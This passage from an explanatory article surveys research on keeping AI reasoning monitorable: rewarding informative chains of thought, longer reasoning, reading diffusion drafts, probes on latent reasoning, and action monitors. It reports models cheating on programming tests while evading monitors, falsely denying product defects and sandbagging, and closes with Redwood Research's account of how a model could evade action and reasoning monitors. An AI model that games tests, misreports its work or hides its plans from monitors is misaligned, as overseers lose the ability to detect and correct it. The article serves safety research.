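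Companies might accept a limit more easily if readable designs could carry more information. *Use more text than one token to avoid neuralese* suggests passing several tokens from each step to the next instead of one, so that less of the vector behind them is lost. But training the model to fit as much of the vector as possible into those tokens could turn the words into a code, which Sheffield and colleagues wouldn't count as readable.

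### Training for informative reasoning

Limiting a model's depth wouldn't stop it from leaving things out of the text it writes. Asking it to be more open doesn't seem to work either. When OpenAI told Astra to make its reasoning easier to monitor, monitors caught no more of its cheating than before, according to the system card passage in *Astra is hard to monitor*.

A developer could reward the model whenever a monitor correctly guesses what the model did. Earlier attempts produced small, inconsistent gains, perhaps because a right-or-wrong signal doesn't show the model how to change its text. The developer also has to know in advance which behaviour to look for.

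*Monitorability Is Trainable*, an October 2026 paper by Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, describes a method that avoids both problems by rewarding a chain of thought for being informative about the output that follows it. The model answers the same prompt several times. The method then compares how probable each output is after its own chain with how probable it is on average after all the chains:

reward = (1/length) × [log p(output | own chain) − log (average of p(output | chain) over all chains)]

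The length is the number of tokens in the output. Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 after three others. The average is 0.3, so the reward is ln(0.8/0.3) ≈ 0.98. If the chain had contained only "Let me think carefully", the answer would be about equally probable after each chain, and the reward would be close to zero. The reward estimates mutual information, which is how much information the chain provides about the output beyond what is already in the prompt.

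The most informative quarter of the chains all get the same reward, so training concentrates on improving the rest. Training also penalizes changes to which outputs follow a given chain. Without this penalty, the model could earn a high reward by using a private code, such as starting a chain with "Well" before one answer and "So" before another, from which a reader would learn nothing. Training doesn't use a monitor, so the model doesn't learn to evade a particular one.

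Anwar and colleagues tried this on three models whose reasoning they had first made worse:

| Model | How its reasoning got worse | Damage | After the new training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Rewards for short reasoning | Quality score on science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4 | Regained 56% of the loss |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Training to pass programming tests while evading a monitor | Monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating | Monitor caught 37.4% |
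| GPT-OSS-120B | Training on documents about hiding product defects and about a monitor | Monitor caught 39.5% of the false denials | Monitor caught 93.1% |

The abstract's claim that the method recovers "most or all" of the lost monitorability is too generous. The first model regained 42% of its lost monitorability on a set of general exam questions and only 24% on competition mathematics. In the programming test, the monitor still missed more than 60% of the cheating. The method did much better on false denials.

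The new training also changed what the models did. The share of the programming model's solutions that cheated fell from 86% to 27%, and the share that were correct rose from 11% to 49%. Most of this improvement came from the chains of thought it wrote, since the old model would also have written correct code after them. False denials of product defects fell from 56% to 25%. These are good outcomes, but they make it harder to tell whether the method would expose a model that kept its bad aims.

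The training also helped a 7-billion-parameter model that nobody had damaged first. Monitors became better at predicting from the model's reasoning whether its answer would be unsafe. On one benchmark, a monitor's accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe answers, rose from 64% to 75%.

The penalty discourages a private code but can't rule one out. A more basic weakness is that a chain of thought can be fully informative about the output and still hide the model's motive. Anwar and colleagues also haven't shown that the gains persist through further reinforcement learning or appear in much stronger models.

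The method would also put training pressure directly on the chain of thought, which OpenAI has promised not to do. This pressure favours disclosure, and in a test on science questions it didn't noticeably increase the model's control over its reasoning. Still, a company that adopted the method would have to replace a simple rule against such pressure with a judgement about which kinds are safe.

That judgement is difficult because experiments have produced conflicting results about when training does harm. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* notes that reinforcement learning made models hide their reasoning in some studies but left it legible in others, and proposes a framework for predicting which will happen. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers can improve monitorability without being designed to. But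 the gains may shrink when training allows longer texts, and reasoning on harder tasks was consistently less monitorable.

### Paying for longer reasoning

A developer can also use a smaller model that reasons for longer in place of a larger one. This takes extra computation, which OpenAI calls the monitorability tax.

Suppose the smaller model has a fifth of the parameters but needs ten times as many tokens. Each token takes about a fifth of the arithmetic, so the whole answer takes about twice as much. The monitor has ten times as much text to read, and the user probably waits longer because the model makes ten times as many passes.

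The experiment with shortened reasoning suggests that part of the benefit may be achievable with shorter reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B originally wrote about 71 sentences of reasoning per science question, and the rewards for brevity cut this to 24. Training for monitorability then raised it to 35, about half the original length, and recovered more than half of the lost quality. When Anwar and colleagues applied the same training to the original model, its reasoning grew from 71 sentences to 115.

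A company can charge customers for extra computation, but a rival with shorter chains can undercut it. The option also works only while a smaller model can do the job. It seems most practical for high-risk work, where a customer might accept a slower answer for a better record.

### Reading a diffusion model's drafts

If models do more of their reasoning in vectors, people might still learn to read those vectors. DiffusionGemma, which revises blocks of text in repeated passes, is a fairly easy case. Engels and colleagues distinguish between understanding a snapshot of its computation and understanding how one snapshot leads to the next.

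The snapshots are mostly readable because they consist largely of guesses at the final text. Even in the first passes, more than 85% of the tokens that the model gave a probability above 3% matched or resembled a nearby word in that text.

The steps between snapshots are harder to follow. Engels and colleagues asked a model how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told it to answer before giving its reasoning. The model first favoured 9, then filled in the reasoning and changed its answer to 8, the correct number. Someone who saw only the finished text might think the model had settled on 8 first and then made up reasoning to justify it.

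In another test, the model had to continue a number sequence and write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to work out later numbers and then replaced it with "Gold". The finished text doesn't show this necessary step, so a monitor might need to see the drafts as well.

On the tests from *Monitoring Monitorability*, DiffusionGemma scored about the same as Gemma 4, even though its chains of thought were shorter. Engels and colleagues warn that later models' reasoning may be less readable. DiffusionGemma's design pushes its vectors towards those of ordinary tokens, and a different design or a lot of reinforcement learning could change that.

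Looped models offer a similar opportunity, because some of them can produce a token after any loop. A commenter on *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent …* who had tried this with Ouro reported that more than 95% of tokens stayed the same from loop to loop. A monitor could focus on the few that changed, where the extra depth made a difference. However, many of those changes only affected phrasing, and another commenter pointed out that single tokens reveal much less than a written argument.

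### Monitoring hidden reasoning

*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compared ordinary and latent reasoning using four versions of a one-billion-parameter model. One answered immediately, one wrote out its reasoning, and two, CODI and SIM-CoT, reasoned in vectors. The prompts sometimes included the right answer as the user's guess, and a monitor had to tell whether the guess had changed the model's answer.

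The most reliable monitor was usually a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal vectors at the answer. On mathematics, a monitor that read the written reasoning did about as well, because that reasoning often contradicted the answer. When the guess had changed the answer, the last calculation disagreed with the answer 79% of the time, compared with 4% otherwise. On everyday questions, the model could easily write a plausible reason for either answer, so reading the text helped much less.

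Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the monitor's access to internal vectors matter more than whether the reasoning is written. Their results on unfamiliar questions are less encouraging for latent reasoning. The table gives the probe's score on question sets it hadn't trained on, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Model | Mathematics | Everyday questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answers immediately | 0.90 | 0.88 |
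| Written reasoning | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Latent reasoning (CODI) | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Latent reasoning (SIM-CoT) | 0.85 | 0.53 |

The probe for SIM-CoT did little better than guessing on the new everyday questions. A probe also needs labelled examples of the behaviour it should detect, whereas a person reading a chain of thought may notice a problem nobody expected. These models are tiny and solve short problems, so the results are weak evidence about reasoning that takes thousands of hidden steps.

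### Translating vectors into text

Tools that translate a network's internal activity into words might make some of this hidden reasoning readable. A simple tool called the logit lens treats a vector from inside the network as if it came from the last layer and lists the tokens the network would then predict. Ferreira and colleagues used it on the hidden reasoning steps. In mathematics, it often produced numbers from the calculation, and a monitor trained on this output did about as well as one that read written reasoning. On everyday questions, it produced mostly unreadable fragments. SIM-CoT includes a decoder trained to turn each hidden step back into words, but on the everyday questions every translation began with "People".

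More ambitious tools use a language model to translate. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders have two parts, one that describes a vector in words and one that rebuilds the vector from the description. If the rebuilt vector is close to the original, the description must contain most of its information. But this method has the same weakness as rewarding informative chains of thought, because the two parts could learn to use words in a way that people misread.

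Engels and colleagues suggest that such tools could replace simpler ones like the logit lens when those no longer work. A commenter on *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent …* expects Anthropic's method to work on looped transformers too, but notes that it relies on both of its parts being further-trained copies of the model they describe.

Pachocki sees great value in training monitors that have access to both a network's internals and its chain of thought. Training that makes the chain of thought more informative may help, because in the experiments by Anwar and colleagues it also made unsafe answers easier to predict from the model's vectors, raising a probe's accuracy on one benchmark from 71% to 80%. A developer would still have to avoid rewarding the model for evading the probe, since models can learn to disguise their vectors as well as their words.

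### What actions can show

Even if a model's reasoning becomes unreadable, a monitor can still watch for actions such as deleting files or attacking a server. In OpenAI's tests, Astra's actions were easier to monitor than Sol's, and *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that monitoring actions can catch most of the more destructive ones by default.

It works less well when the act looks innocent. A deliberately wrong answer looks like a mistake, and a model that behaves well because it suspects a test looks like one that always behaves well. Investigators can sometimes detect sandbagging by comparing results, for instance when a model fails questions that are easier than others it gets right. But this takes many answers, while a single sentence in the chain of thought could reveal it.

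Redwood Research points out that a model can evade a monitor that sees only its actions by planning at length how to make a harmful act look harmless. If the monitor sees only its reasoning, the model can do something obviously harmful that takes hardly any reasoning. To evade both kinds of monitor, it has to work out a well-disguised act without writing down the plan, which is hardest when the plan is long.
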